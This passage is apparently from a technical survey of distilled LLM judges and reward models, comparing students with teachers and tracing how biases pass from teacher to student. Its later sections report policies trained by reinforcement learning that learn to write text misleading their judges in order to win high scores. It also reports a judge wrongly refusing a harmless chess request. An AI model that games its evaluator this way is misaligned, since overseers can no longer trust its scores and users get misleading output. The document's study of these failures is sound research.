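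| Think-RM, 8B | QwQ-32B | RewardBench | – | 85.44 | 86.35 |
| CE-RM, 4B | Qwen3-Max | RewardBench | 90.6 | – | 89.0 |
| CE-RM, 4B | Qwen3-Max | RewardBench 2 | 79.8 | – | 74.6 |
| CE-RM, 4B | Qwen3-Max | RM-Bench | 83.0 | – | 79.8 |
| TIR-Judge, distilled, 4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average of five | 71.2 | – | 69.7 |
| TIR-Judge, distilled, 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average of five | 71.2 | – | 73.7 |

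None of these rows has all three scores, so none of them shows how much of the distance to the teacher each stage covered.

RM-R1's main comparison includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than the one that wrote the traces. RM-R1 beats it by more than nine points on average, but this doesn't show how RM-R1 compares with Claude 3.7 or o3. The best available hint comes from two other groups' results on HelpSteer3. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80.4%, and Lai and colleagues measured the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 at 75.1%. The groups used different prompts and perhaps different samples, but the five-point gap makes it doubtful that RM-R1 had surpassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on such pairs.

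QwQ-32B's score is missing, and we can't tell whether Think-RM beat this teacher from the number of pairs left after Hong and colleagues filtered its traces. Of about 10,000 pairs, 6,000 remained. If QwQ-32B had failed on all the others, its accuracy would be at most 60%, far below Think-RM's 81.53% on HelpSteer2. But the untrained Llama model, a quarter of QwQ-32B's size, scored 67.47% on held-out pairs from the same collection, so it is much more likely that something besides the filter removed many of the pairs.

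CE-RM trails its teacher on all three benchmarks, by 1.6, 5.2 and 3.2 points, which is still impressive for a model with 4 billion parameters. When Hu and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each answer, CE-RM's RM-Bench score rose to 83.2%, just above Qwen3-Max's 83.0%. They list no averaged score for Qwen3-Max, which would probably also benefit from averaging.

CE-RM had little chance to learn from pairs that its teacher misjudged. Hu and colleagues filtered the pairs for both the warm start and reinforcement learning, keeping a pair only if Qwen3-Max, under at least one set of criteria, had scored the preferred answer higher in all nine comparisons. About 5,700 of 12,000 pairs passed. The filter removes some bad labels, but it also removes every pair on which Qwen3-Max consistently preferred the wrong answer. R1-Reward instead used reinforcement learning on the pairs that GPT-4o had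 found difficult or never judged correctly.

The distilled 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge is the clearest case here of a student with a higher overall score than its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It beats Gemini on four of the five benchmarks, with the largest gap on PPE Correctness (71.0% to 61.9%). If both models judged the same pairs, TIR-Judge must have been right on at least 9 of every 38 that Gemini missed. Guessing would get about 19 of those right, so this proves only that TIR-Judge didn't share all of Gemini's errors.

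Gemini's traces probably contribute little to the advantage, because TIR-Judge-Zero, which had no teacher, averages 73.8% at the same size. TIR-Judge can run programs, and the gaps are largest on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench, where a program can often check the answer. If Gemini judged without that tool, some of the student's lead comes from the tool. A fairer test would let Gemini run programs too.

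### Reinforcement learning first, distillation second

In RM-OPD, Su and colleagues reverse the usual order. They first use reinforcement learning to train three specialist judges, for mathematics, code and safety, and then distil them into one student.

Their reason is that subjects can interfere with each other when a single judge learns them together. In one of their experiments, a judge trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code lost about three points in mathematics when they added safety to its training. A parameter change that helps the judge recognise a harmful request can undo something it needs for checking a proof.

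The specialists start from the same base model as the student, so they have no knowledge from a larger model to pass on. They learn from about 25,000 preference pairs each. Su and colleagues then give the student a pair, let it write its own critique, and have the specialist for that subject calculate how probable it would have found each token. This is on-policy distillation. The student minimises

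$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\theta,i,t}\,\|\,q_{i,t}\right)$$

where *p* is the student's probability distribution over the next token at position *t* of critique *i*, *q* is the specialist's distribution at the same point, *T*<sub>i</sub> is the length of the critique, and *N* is the total number of tokens. The loss grows when the student favours tokens that the specialist finds unlikely.

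In practice, Su and colleagues compare the probabilities of only the token that the student actually wrote. Each token gets the signal

$$a_{i,t} = \log q_{i,t}(j_{i,t}) - \log p_{\theta,i,t}(j_{i,t})$$

where *j*<sub>i,t</sub> is that token, and they limit the result to between −10 and 10. If the student gave a word a probability of 60% and the specialist gives it 6%, the signal is −2.3 and training makes the word less likely. If the student gave it 45% and the specialist 90%, the signal is +0.69.

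The student can therefore be rewarded for one sentence of a critique and penalized for the next, which isn't possible in GRPO with a verdict reward. The student also gets feedback on its own text, including what it writes after a mistake, which it doesn't get in a warm start.

Critiques of mathematics are long and supplied 63% of the tokens, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. Su and colleagues weight the subjects so that each counts equally, which at these proportions means multiplying the signal by about 0.5 for mathematics, 1.5 for code and 2.3 for safety. Without the weights, the student scored 3.4 points lower in code and 2.5 lower in safety, while its mathematics score barely changed.

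They also give each specialist a page of criteria while it scores the student's text, but keep the criteria out of the student's prompt, so the student learns to judge as though it had read them. In one of their examples, a user asks for the best way to "destroy" an opponent in chess. One answer declines and recommends sportsmanship, while the other advises the user to control the centre, develop the pieces and attack. A judge trained by mixed-domain reinforcement learning chose the refusal because it took the wording as a sign of harmful intent. The RM-OPD student chose the advice. It may have learned this from the safety criteria, which include a warning against refusing harmless requests that sound alarming and mention games.

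### Whether RM-OPD surpasses its teachers

Su and colleagues compare their student with a judge trained by reinforcement learning on the same 74,000 pairs mixed together. The scores are averages over 16 tests, and each specialist takes only the tests in its own subject.

| Base model | Specialists | Mixed-domain RL | RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.41 | 71.45 | 75.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.11 | 72.72 | 76.06 |

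The paper reports relative gains of 4.60–5.55% over mixed-domain training, with scores rising by 3.34 and 3.96 points. The two methods use the same data and base models, but RM-OPD uses more computation because it needs three specialists trained beforehand. Running mixed-domain reinforcement learning longer, to match that computation, would show whether the difference contributes to the gain. Su and colleagues' curves suggest that longer training wouldn't help much in mathematics, where mixed-domain training levels off at a lower score.

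They also claim a "teacher-surpassing" effect. With the Qwen model, the student averages two points less than the specialists and trails them on 12 of the 16 tests. With the DeepSeek-distilled model, it averages 0.95 points more, because it beats the safety specialist by 6 to 8 points on three of the safety tests. Across the other 13 tests combined, the specialists are slightly ahead.

The safety specialist seems to have been a weak teacher on those three tests. The judge from mixed-domain training beat it on all of them too, by half a point to two points. Training on mathematics and code may have made both judges more careful in general than a model trained only on safety pairs. That would be an advantage of combining specialists, but it is different from correcting a teacher within its own subject.

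The criteria also make it unclear whether the student surpasses its teachers, the specialists. The specialists had the criteria when they scored the student's critiques, but not when they took the tests. On 12 tests, the student averages 79.49% and the specialists 79.11%. Su and colleagues found that the criteria raised the student's average by 1.70 points, so without them it would have scored about 77.8%, below the specialists. Testing the specialists with their criteria would show whether the student outscores them as they were when they taught it.

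RM-OPD uses preference labels only to train the specialists, and the student learns only from the specialists' probabilities. If a specialist is uncertain, the student may still reach a better verdict by drawing on what it learned from the others. But Su and colleagues acknowledge that when a specialist assigns high probability to a wrong verdict, training pushes the student toward the same error.

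The method also limits the choice of teacher. It requires the teacher's probability for every token, and in Su and colleagues' version, the teacher and student must also split text into tokens the same way. Claude and o3, which supplied RM-R1's critiques, could not serve as teachers through an interface that returns only text.

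## What a teacher's blind spot is and how it reaches the student

Like the specialists in RM-OPD, a teacher that only writes critiques can pass on its mistakes. The student learns from every token of a critique, but developers usually check only the final verdict.

### Blind spots and other errors

A blind spot is a class of inputs on which a judge consistently errs in the same direction. Random errors vary from run to run, so taking a majority vote over several runs reduces them. If a judge has a 70% chance of choosing correctly on each reading of a pair, a majority vote over five runs will be right 84% of the time. On a blind spot, the judge gives the same wrong verdict in nearly every run, so voting doesn't help.

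One common blind spot is a judge's preference for its own style. A model that writes long answers full of references may favour such answers even when they don't answer the question. A judge can also have a blind spot if it never considers a relevant criterion. In the sickle-cell case, the judge trained by RL without a warm start left accuracy out of its criteria. If it did so for every medical request, it would regularly prefer well-organised answers to correct ones.

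If a judge guesses when it can't solve a problem, it will err in both directions, so its limited ability doesn't create a blind spot. But often the judge reaches a wrong answer without detecting the mistake. Suppose a user asks how many ways four people can sit around a round table. The answer is usually 6, because rotating the whole table doesn't create a new arrangement, but a judge that overlooks this gets 24. It will then prefer answers with the same mistake to correct ones on every question of this kind.

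Some apparent errors are only differences of taste. One reader wants a recipe in five lines, and another wants every step explained. A judge that always prefers the detailed recipe has a blind spot only if its developers meant it to predict the preferences of people who want the short one.

### When a blind spot is inherited

A student that shares a blind spot with its teacher may have had it already, since most language models learn from similar text. The blind spot is inherited if training on the teacher's output caused it. To show this, researchers have to estimate what the student would have been like without that teacher.

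The simplest control is the same student without the teacher's critiques. If the errors appear only after the warm start, something in the warm start caused them, but another teacher's critiques might have had the same effect. Researchers can check this by training a second copy of the student on another teacher's critiques of the same pairs. They can also run the teacher on the same test, because a student can develop a blind spot during the warm start that its teacher doesn't have.

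### What a check on verdicts misses

A blind spot reaches the student most directly through wrong verdicts. If a teacher prefers its own answer in a pair where the other is better, the student learns to make the same choice. Developers can filter out these traces by comparing their verdicts with independent labels, but this check depends on the quality of the labels. If the labels came from GPT-4o, as some of those for RRM did, the check would miss any preference that the teacher shares with GPT-4o.

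A critique can also pass on a bias through its wording and criteria, even when its verdict is right. Suppose one answer contains a factual error and the other is correct and more detailed. The teacher picks the correct one but praises its depth and many references. The verdict matches the label, so the trace stays in the training set, and the student learns to favor depth and references.

Students pick up a teacher's sentence patterns as well as its conclusions. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's text in summarisation, question answering and instruction following. Shared phrases were an unreliable clue, but students favoured similar sequences of word classes to their teachers, such as an adjective followed by a noun. This result does not show that students also copy their teachers' standards of judgement.

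Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If a teacher never checks whether a medical answer tells the reader when to seek urgent help, a program that searches its traces for errors will find nothing false about this. Developers would notice the omission only if they compared the critiques with a list of points that someone else thought important.

The choice of examples can also pass on a bias, and filtering out traces with wrong verdicts can make this worse. Suppose the more detailed answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. A teacher biased toward detail judges 57 of those correctly, but only 20 of the 40 in which the plainer answer is better. Filtering leaves 77 traces, all with correct verdicts, but the detailed answer wins in 74% of them, compared with 60% of the original pairs.

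Checking verdicts therefore catches only wrong verdicts. Giving the teacher the labels avoids the lopsided selection, but the critiques can still contain bad reasons or omit good ones.

### Students that prefer their teacher's answers

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran an experiment with both controls. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on GPT-4's evaluations of about 3,400 pairs from the AutoJ-pairwise collection, and trained other copies on evaluations by GPT-3.5 and by Qwen2.5-7B. They used only supervised fine-tuning, so the results describe a judge after its warm start. None of the other studies of inheritance discussed here adds reinforcement learning with a verdict reward either.

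Two tests measured the judges' preference for GPT-4's answers. The first used a subset of OffsetBias in which GPT-4 wrote the worse answer in every pair, because the dataset's creators had given it misleading instructions or told it to include errors. A judge that favours GPT-4 will score low on this test. The second used ordinary pairs from MT-Bench in which one answer came from GPT-4. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 62.8% of these pairs.

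| Source of the evaluations | OffsetBias accuracy | GPT-4's answer chosen, MT-Bench | Accuracy on full MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.2 | – | 57.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4 | 18.2 | 75.3 | 70.0 | 96.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9 | 66.5 | 69.5 | 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 91.5 |

Training on GPT-4's evaluations made the student much better on the standard benchmarks but 14 points worse on OffsetBias, while training on Qwen's evaluations improved both scores. The student trained on GPT-4's evaluations also chose GPT-4's ordinary answers eight or nine points more often than students with other teachers. Both comparisons show that the student inherited part of this preference from GPT-4.

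The student didn't inherit all of this weakness from GPT-4. Before GPT-4 taught it anything, it scored only 32.2% on OffsetBias, where guessing would get 50%, so more than half of its final shortfall was already there. We also can't tell from OffsetBias whether the student prefers GPT-4's style or is fooled by fluent but wrong answers in general, because GPT-4 wrote all the wrong answers. The MT-Bench result is better evidence about style.

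This bias can go undetected on a standard benchmark or even raise a judge's score. On MT-Bench pairs that include an answer from GPT-4, a judge that always chose that answer would agree with people 62.8% of the time.

Liu, Li and colleagues also tested whether the bias came from GPT-4's verdicts or its critiques. They kept only the training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same answer, so the two students had identical labels but different critiques. They did this for AutoJ-pairwise and for 2,000 pairs from another collection. The table shows accuracy on OffsetBias.

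| Training pairs | Student of GPT-3.5 | Student of GPT-4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise, all | 26.9 | 18.2 | 8.7 |
| AutoJ-pairwise, same labels | 23.0 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| Preference Collection, all | 31.4 | 25.3 | 6.1 |
| Preference Collection, same labels | 32.0 | 24.7 | 7.3 |

Because the labels were identical, the gaps of 5.0 and 7.3 points must come from the critiques, apart from any noise in training. This is direct evidence that a check on verdicts can miss a bias. Consistent with this, GPT-4's critiques praised informativeness, extensive citations and depth of reasoning, and in one case its student gave so much weight to vivid, knowledgeable writing that it missed that the answer was irrelevant to the question.

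The evidence that labels matter too is weaker. Liu, Li and colleagues say that the gap is smaller when the labels are the same, but this holds only for AutoJ-pairwise. Even there, the gap shrank because GPT-3.5's student got worse, while GPT-4's student stayed about the same. On MT-Bench, by contrast, removing disagreements lowered the preference for GPT-4's answers from around 75% to 68.6% for the Preference Collection, but made almost no difference for AutoJ-pairwise. Labels probably contribute, but these results don't show how much.

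Nobody has run this experiment with Claude as the teacher. For RM-R1, it would mean training copies of the same Qwen model on traces by Claude, o3 and an unrelated model, then testing them on pairs in which Claude wrote the worse answer.

### Adding a second model

One remedy is to have a second teacher judge the same pairs and keep only those on which the two agree. Suppose each teacher is wrong on 20 of 100 pairs. If their errors are independent, both will be right on about 64 pairs and both wrong on about 4, so about 6% of the verdicts kept will be wrong. If they share a blind spot and err on the same 20 pairs, they will agree on all 100, and the check will remove none of the errors.

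Chen and colleagues paired RM-R1's two teachers for their different strengths, not to check each other. o3 never reviewed the critiques in which Claude reached the right verdict, so any bad reasons in those critiques stayed.

Simply mixing two teachers' evaluations helps only if the second teacher lacks the first one's bias. When Liu, Li and colleagues combined GPT-4's evaluations with GPT-3.5's, the student scored 19.4% on OffsetBias, hardly better than with GPT-4 alone. Combining GPT-4's evaluations with Qwen's instead raised the score to 33.5%.

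Their own method, AGDe-Judge, uses the second model as an assistant that corrects the teacher. They first train a small Llama model with DPO on 1,000 pairs for which the teacher and assistant chose the same answer. For every pair, they then calculate

$$t = \log \frac{M(r_w \mid q)}{M_{\mathrm{ref}}(r_w \mid q)} - \log \frac{M(r_l \mid q)}{M_{\mathrm{ref}}(r_l \mid q)}$$

where *q* is the request, *r*<sub>w</sub> is the answer labelled as better and *r*<sub>l</sub> is the other answer. *M* and *M*<sub>ref</sub> are the probabilities that the Llama model assigns after and before DPO. A large *t* means that DPO made the labelled winner more probable relative to the loser. They drop pairs with *t* below 5 because those labels are more likely to be wrong.

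The assistant then lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's critique to account for them. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the full method raised the student's OffsetBias score from 18.2% to 39.1%. Filtering only the labels raised it to 27.4%, and rewriting only the critiques raised it to 33.5%, which again suggests that more of the bias came from the critiques than from the labels.

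The improvement is large, but the corrected student still chose the deliberately bad answer 61% of the time. The improvement also depends on the threshold for *t*. With a threshold of 10 instead of 5, the score was only 23.9%, possibly because too few pairs were left. When Qwen was the assistant, the full method scored 37.3%, barely above the 36.0% of a student that had learned from Qwen alone. A developer who cared mainly about bias toward GPT-4 could therefore get most of the benefit by choosing a different teacher. The full method did help on RewardBench, where it scored 94.5% compared with 91.5%.

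### Judges that favour a related model's students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a bias that is easy to confuse with the one in AGDe-Judge. In AGDe-Judge, the judge had learned from a teacher and preferred that teacher's answers. In preference leakage, the judge is usually an ordinary strong model, and the model that writes the answers has learned from the judge or from a model related to it.

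They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 requests. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the three strong models judge the students against one another. For strong models *i* and *j*, they measured the bias as

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

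where *W*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of comparisons that model *i*'s student wins when *j* is the judge. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

Averaged over two benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1% and 1.7%. The bias appeared only in pairs that included Gemini, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences.

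Style affected the judges' decisions even though they could not recognize their own students' answers. When Li, Sun and colleagues tested them on this, they did no better than chance. Yet in a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The bias also depended on how the students had learned. Students that imitated a strong model's answers had an average score of 23.6%, compared with 5.2% for students trained by DPO on its preferences. This is consistent with students picking up more of a teacher's habits from its text than from its verdicts. The comparison isn't exact, because the DPO students had first learned from human-written examples.

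These results don't show that a distilled judge inherits anything, because in the inheritance experiment the model that wrote the training answers descended from the judge, not the other way round. But the two biases could combine. If developers train a policy on Claude's answers and score it with a judge trained on Claude's critiques, the policy will write in a style that the judge may have learned to prefer.

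### Blind spots that the teacher lacks

Some blind spots in distilled judges don't come from the teacher. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* tested four fine-tuned judges on LLMBar, which has one ordinary set of answer pairs and four adversarial sets. In the adversarial sets, the wrong answer looks better than the right one, for example because it is longer or more fluent.

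| Judge | Source of its evaluations | Ordinary | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7B | GPT-4 | 62.0 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 46.8 | 28.3 |
| Prometheus, 7B | GPT-4 | 53.0 | 22.4 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| PandaLM, 7B | GPT-3.5 | 59.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 42.6 | 26.1 |
| Auto-J, 13B | GPT-4 | 70.0 | 20.9 | 21.7 | 46.8 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4 | – | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |

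JudgeLM, Prometheus and Auto-J scored below 50% on all four adversarial sets, so on each set they preferred the better-looking answer more often than not. GPT-4, their teacher, scored between 64% and 77%, so they can't have learned this weakness by copying its verdicts on such pairs. PandaLM, which learned from GPT-3.5's evaluations, had the same weakness. This suggests that the weakness doesn't depend on having GPT-4 as the teacher, though one judge is only a rough control.

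The weakness might come from the judges' base models, since all four are from the Llama family. It might also come from the training pairs, if the better-looking answer usually won in them. A classifier built on DeBERTa, which is not a Llama model, also scored below 50% on three of the adversarial sets, which points toward the pairs. The comparison still needs the Llama models' scores from before they were trained as judges. If those scores were much higher, the weakness would count as inherited through the choice of examples, even though GPT-4 itself doesn't have it.

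The four judges did much better on data similar to their training data. On its own test set, JudgeLM scored 82.4%, close to the 84.2% of a later version of GPT-4. On multi-turn conversations from MT-Bench, it scored 48.7%, compared with GPT-4's 66.9%. These early judges wrote little or no reasoning before their verdicts, so a judge like RM-R1 may be less easily influenced by an answer's superficial features.

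Developers can also leave the judge unchanged and add a separate bias detector, as Yang, Bao and colleagues did in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. Their detector reads the pair of answers and the judge's verdict, then writes an analysis of whether any of four biases, such as favouring longer answers, affected the verdict. If it finds a bias, the judge uses the analysis to reconsider.

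An 8-billion-parameter detector raised the average accuracy of eight judges by 37.2 points on Yang, Bao and colleagues' own test of length bias. That test was extreme, because its right answers were about 2 tokens long and its wrong ones about 139. On length bias in LLMBar, the same detector raised the average only from 68.1% to 69.1%, although a 14-billion-parameter version raised it to 79.2%.

The detector is itself distilled from a stronger reasoning model. Yang, Bao and colleagues trained it on about 1,670 of that model's analyses, after discarding those that reached the wrong conclusion. It can therefore inherit blind spots in the same ways as a judge, and it looks only for biases that its developers thought to name. Training on the written analyses still helped somewhat. A version trained only on yes-or-no labels learned to flag any choice of the longer answer, and it was wrong in every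 case where the longer answer was correct.

### Claude as teacher and Qwen as student

Two other lines of research suggest that distillation might pass on faults in less obvious ways. Whether their findings apply to RM-R1 depends on how its teachers and student are related and how long the warm start lasts.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, asked whether a student can exploit its teacher's imperfections. They used one model as an oracle to define the ideal answers, distilled a teacher from it, and then distilled a student from the teacher. Teacher hacking occurs when the student keeps getting closer to the teacher while moving further from the oracle.

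This happened when the student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, but not when the teacher or the student wrote new answers throughout training. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the variety of the data. They measured distances between probability distributions, not errors in verdicts, and their student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Claude supplies only text, but fine-tuning on a teacher's text has the same expected loss as one version of their method, so the risk doesn't depend on having those probabilities.

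RM-R1 trained its student on a fixed set of traces, but for only one pass. Fixed answers differ from new ones mainly when the student sees them again, so teacher hacking is probably a small risk for RM-R1. The risk would be larger for a developer who repeated a few thousand traces many times. Avoiding teacher hacking doesn't remove a teacher's blind spots, because a student that copied its teacher perfectly would have all of them.

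The other line of research concerns traits that pass from teacher to student through seemingly unrelated data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a teacher with some trait, such as a preference for owls, write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. An earlier version of the paper, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), reports the same effect with code and reasoning traces. Filtering the traces by meaning could not remove such a signal.

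The effect appeared only when the teacher and student shared a base model, so it shouldn't pass from Claude to Qwen. RM-OPD and TIR-Judge-Zero are closer to that condition. RM-OPD's specialists and student start from the same model, and in TIR-Judge-Zero the original model learns from traces by its own later version. But Cloud and colleagues tested only simple traits, and nobody has shown that a judge's standards can pass this way.

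The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in Qwen and Gemma models only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of trainable parameters to a frozen model. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals with the system prompt used in training, but in about 13% without it. The untrained model did so in 8.9%.

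A change of prompt would protect a judge less than it would a chatbot, because developers normally train and run a judge with the same instructions. For RM-R1, though, the ordinary routes are the greater concern. They don't require a shared base model, since GPT-4's preferences reached Mistral through critiques that anyone could read.

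## What happens when a model is trained against a distilled judge

A blind spot that lowers a judge's benchmark score by less than a point may still seriously damage a policy trained with that judge, because training keeps shifting the policy toward answers that the judge scores higher.

Suppose a trick always gets the judge's top score, and one in 1,000 of a policy's answers uses it. In a benchmark of 3,000 pairs, the trick would appear about six times and hardly affect the judge's accuracy. But a policy that writes eight answers to each of 1,024 requests would use it about eight times in a single training step. If the other seven answers to the same request all get one lower score, GRPO gives the answer with the trick an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The trick becomes more common, so the next steps reward it more often.

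### What accuracy on fixed pairs predicts

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained two kinds of Qwen3 judge to compare short stories. The reasoning judges learned by GRPO, without a teacher's critiques, and the answer-only judges learned to give verdicts by supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

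Both kinds of judge then trained policies through online DPO, in which the judge repeatedly chooses between two new answers from the policy. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the answer-only judge's policy peaked at an Elo rating of 961, while the reasoning judge's policy peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the best version of the reasoning judge's policy would beat its last version about 85% of the time.

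These ratings come from a reference judge with 32 billion parameters, which agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of story pairs. The reference is also an answer-only judge, so it may share weaknesses with the judges that performed better. A small follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive.

Judge accuracy is more informative when judges differ widely. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics problems, using ordinary language models to judge whether solutions were right without seeing the correct answer. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100%, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 33% to 2%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58%, and the share that were correct stayed at 33%. Even the larger judge accepted a fluent solution that added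 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones at the start of training tended to be fooled less by the end (correlation −0.69). A benchmark can therefore help developers rule out a poor judge, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good ones.

### Three policies and up to 1,200 steps

Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of distilled judges as rewards. They trained all their Qwen3 judges to match gpt-oss-120b's scores, and trained the distilled ones to imitate its reasoning as well. They then used these judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B policies with GRPO on about 117,000 requests that the judges had not seen in training.

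The reward was the judge's expected score on a scale from 0 to 9. If a judge gave a 60% probability to an 8 and 40% to a 9, the reward was 8.4. A full training run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which ran only the judge. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the teacher on fixed answers (Krippendorff's alpha times 100) and how the policies trained against it scored by the end of training.

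| Judge | Agreement with the teacher | Policies' scores from the judge | Policies' scores from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.82 | High | Low |
| Answer-only with the teacher's criteria, 14B | 89.72 | High | Low |
| RL without a warm start, 4B | 85.10 | High | Low |
| RL without a warm start, 8B | 85.99 | High | Low |
| Warm start, then RL, 4B | 85.94 | High | High |
| Warm start, then RL, 8B | 89.34 | High | High |

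A judge's agreement with the teacher on fixed answers doesn't predict how the teacher will score the policies trained against that judge (last column). The 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge agreed with the teacher more closely than the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge did, but the teacher gave high scores only to the distilled judge's policies. When the answer-only judge was given criteria that the teacher had written for each request, its agreement was the highest in the table, but the teacher still gave its policies low scores.

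With larger answer-only judges, the teacher's scores peaked higher and fell later. A KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point didn't prevent the fall at any of the four strengths Liu and colleagues tried.

When policies were trained against any distilled judge except the smallest, the teacher's scores for them rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, the teacher's scores still fell late in training, though by less than with an answer-only judge of the same size.

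Judges trained on longer reasoning also produced better policies on average. The judge trained on the teacher's brief, low-effort reasoning gave high scores sooner to policies trained against it, but the teacher's scores for those policies fell badly. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they still did worse than policies trained against the high-effort judge.

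### How the most successful policy got its scores

Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the Llama policy they had trained against the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge. The policy had learned to write text that misleads a judge about the request and the quality of the output, instead of doing what the user asked, and it did this consistently. By the teacher's scores alone, the distilled judges look like a clear success.

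The teacher's instructions already told it to give very low marks to text crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The policy scored 89.6% on the 250 creative-writing requests with GPT-4.1 as the judge, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3, 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 36.4% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model tuned by Nvidia. The policy scored 39.1% on 500 harder requests, many of them in programming and mathematics.

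Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy against a distilled judge that compares pairs of answers. With the benchmark's correction for style, this policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, again with misleading outputs. Without the correction, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%.

The policies that started from Qwen models didn't reach this level on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that the starting models explain the difference. Luck in a policy's early samples may also affect whether it finds such a strategy. Repeating the runs from each starting model would test this.

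### Shorter runs with reported gains

Other groups report that policies improved when trained against warm-started judges. Hong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 requests, using Think-RM to compare its answers with one another. GPT-4 then compared the policy's answers with those of a reference model on AlpacaEval 2. The last column of the table gives the estimated win rate if both models' answers had been equally long.

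| Judge used in training | Win rate | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 31.1 | 24.5 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.1 | 27.5 |
| Judge with short critiques by QwQ-32B | 41.1 | 31.7 |
| Think-RM, choosing the better answer | 47.2 | 31.6 |

Think-RM's policy wins far more often than the untrained one, and about seven points of the gain remain after adjusting for length. But the adjustment removes its lead over the policy trained with short critiques. Its answers were 24% longer than the untrained policy's, and GPT-4 apparently favored longer answers. Hong and colleagues note that the two judges were about equally accurate on this kind of request, at 65.0% and 64.4%. The scalar model's lower score is harder to interpret because its policy learned from separate scores and the others learned from comparisons.

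Hu and colleagues used CE-RM to train Qwen3-8B for 250 steps on requests from the same Tulu 3 collection that Liu and colleagues used. The policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 14.4% to 49.1% on creative writing and from 9.8% to 18.2% on the harder requests. Training the same model with CompassJudger1-32B as the judge raised the scores to only 39.4% and 13.6%. CE-RM also averaged 77.4% accuracy on fixed pairs across five benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for CompassJudger1-32B, so in this case the judge with the higher benchmark accuracy was also the better reward.

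Hu and colleagues argue that there is a gap between judges' benchmark scores and their usefulness in training partly because most judges compare pairs of answers, which is slow and awkward when a policy writes many answers to one request. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training with a judge that compared pairs took about six times as long as training with one that scored single answers. But scoring single answers doesn't protect a judge from exploitation, since the policy that scored 89.6% had trained against a judge of this kind.

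CE-RM's gains could be real. A score of 49.1% puts the policy about level with the benchmark's reference model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is believable for a well-trained model of this size. The gain is much larger on creative writing than on the harder requests, which could mean that the policy learned to write better prose or that it learned to write what language-model judges score highly. The benchmark score can't distinguish between these explanations, but people could by reading a few dozen outputs.

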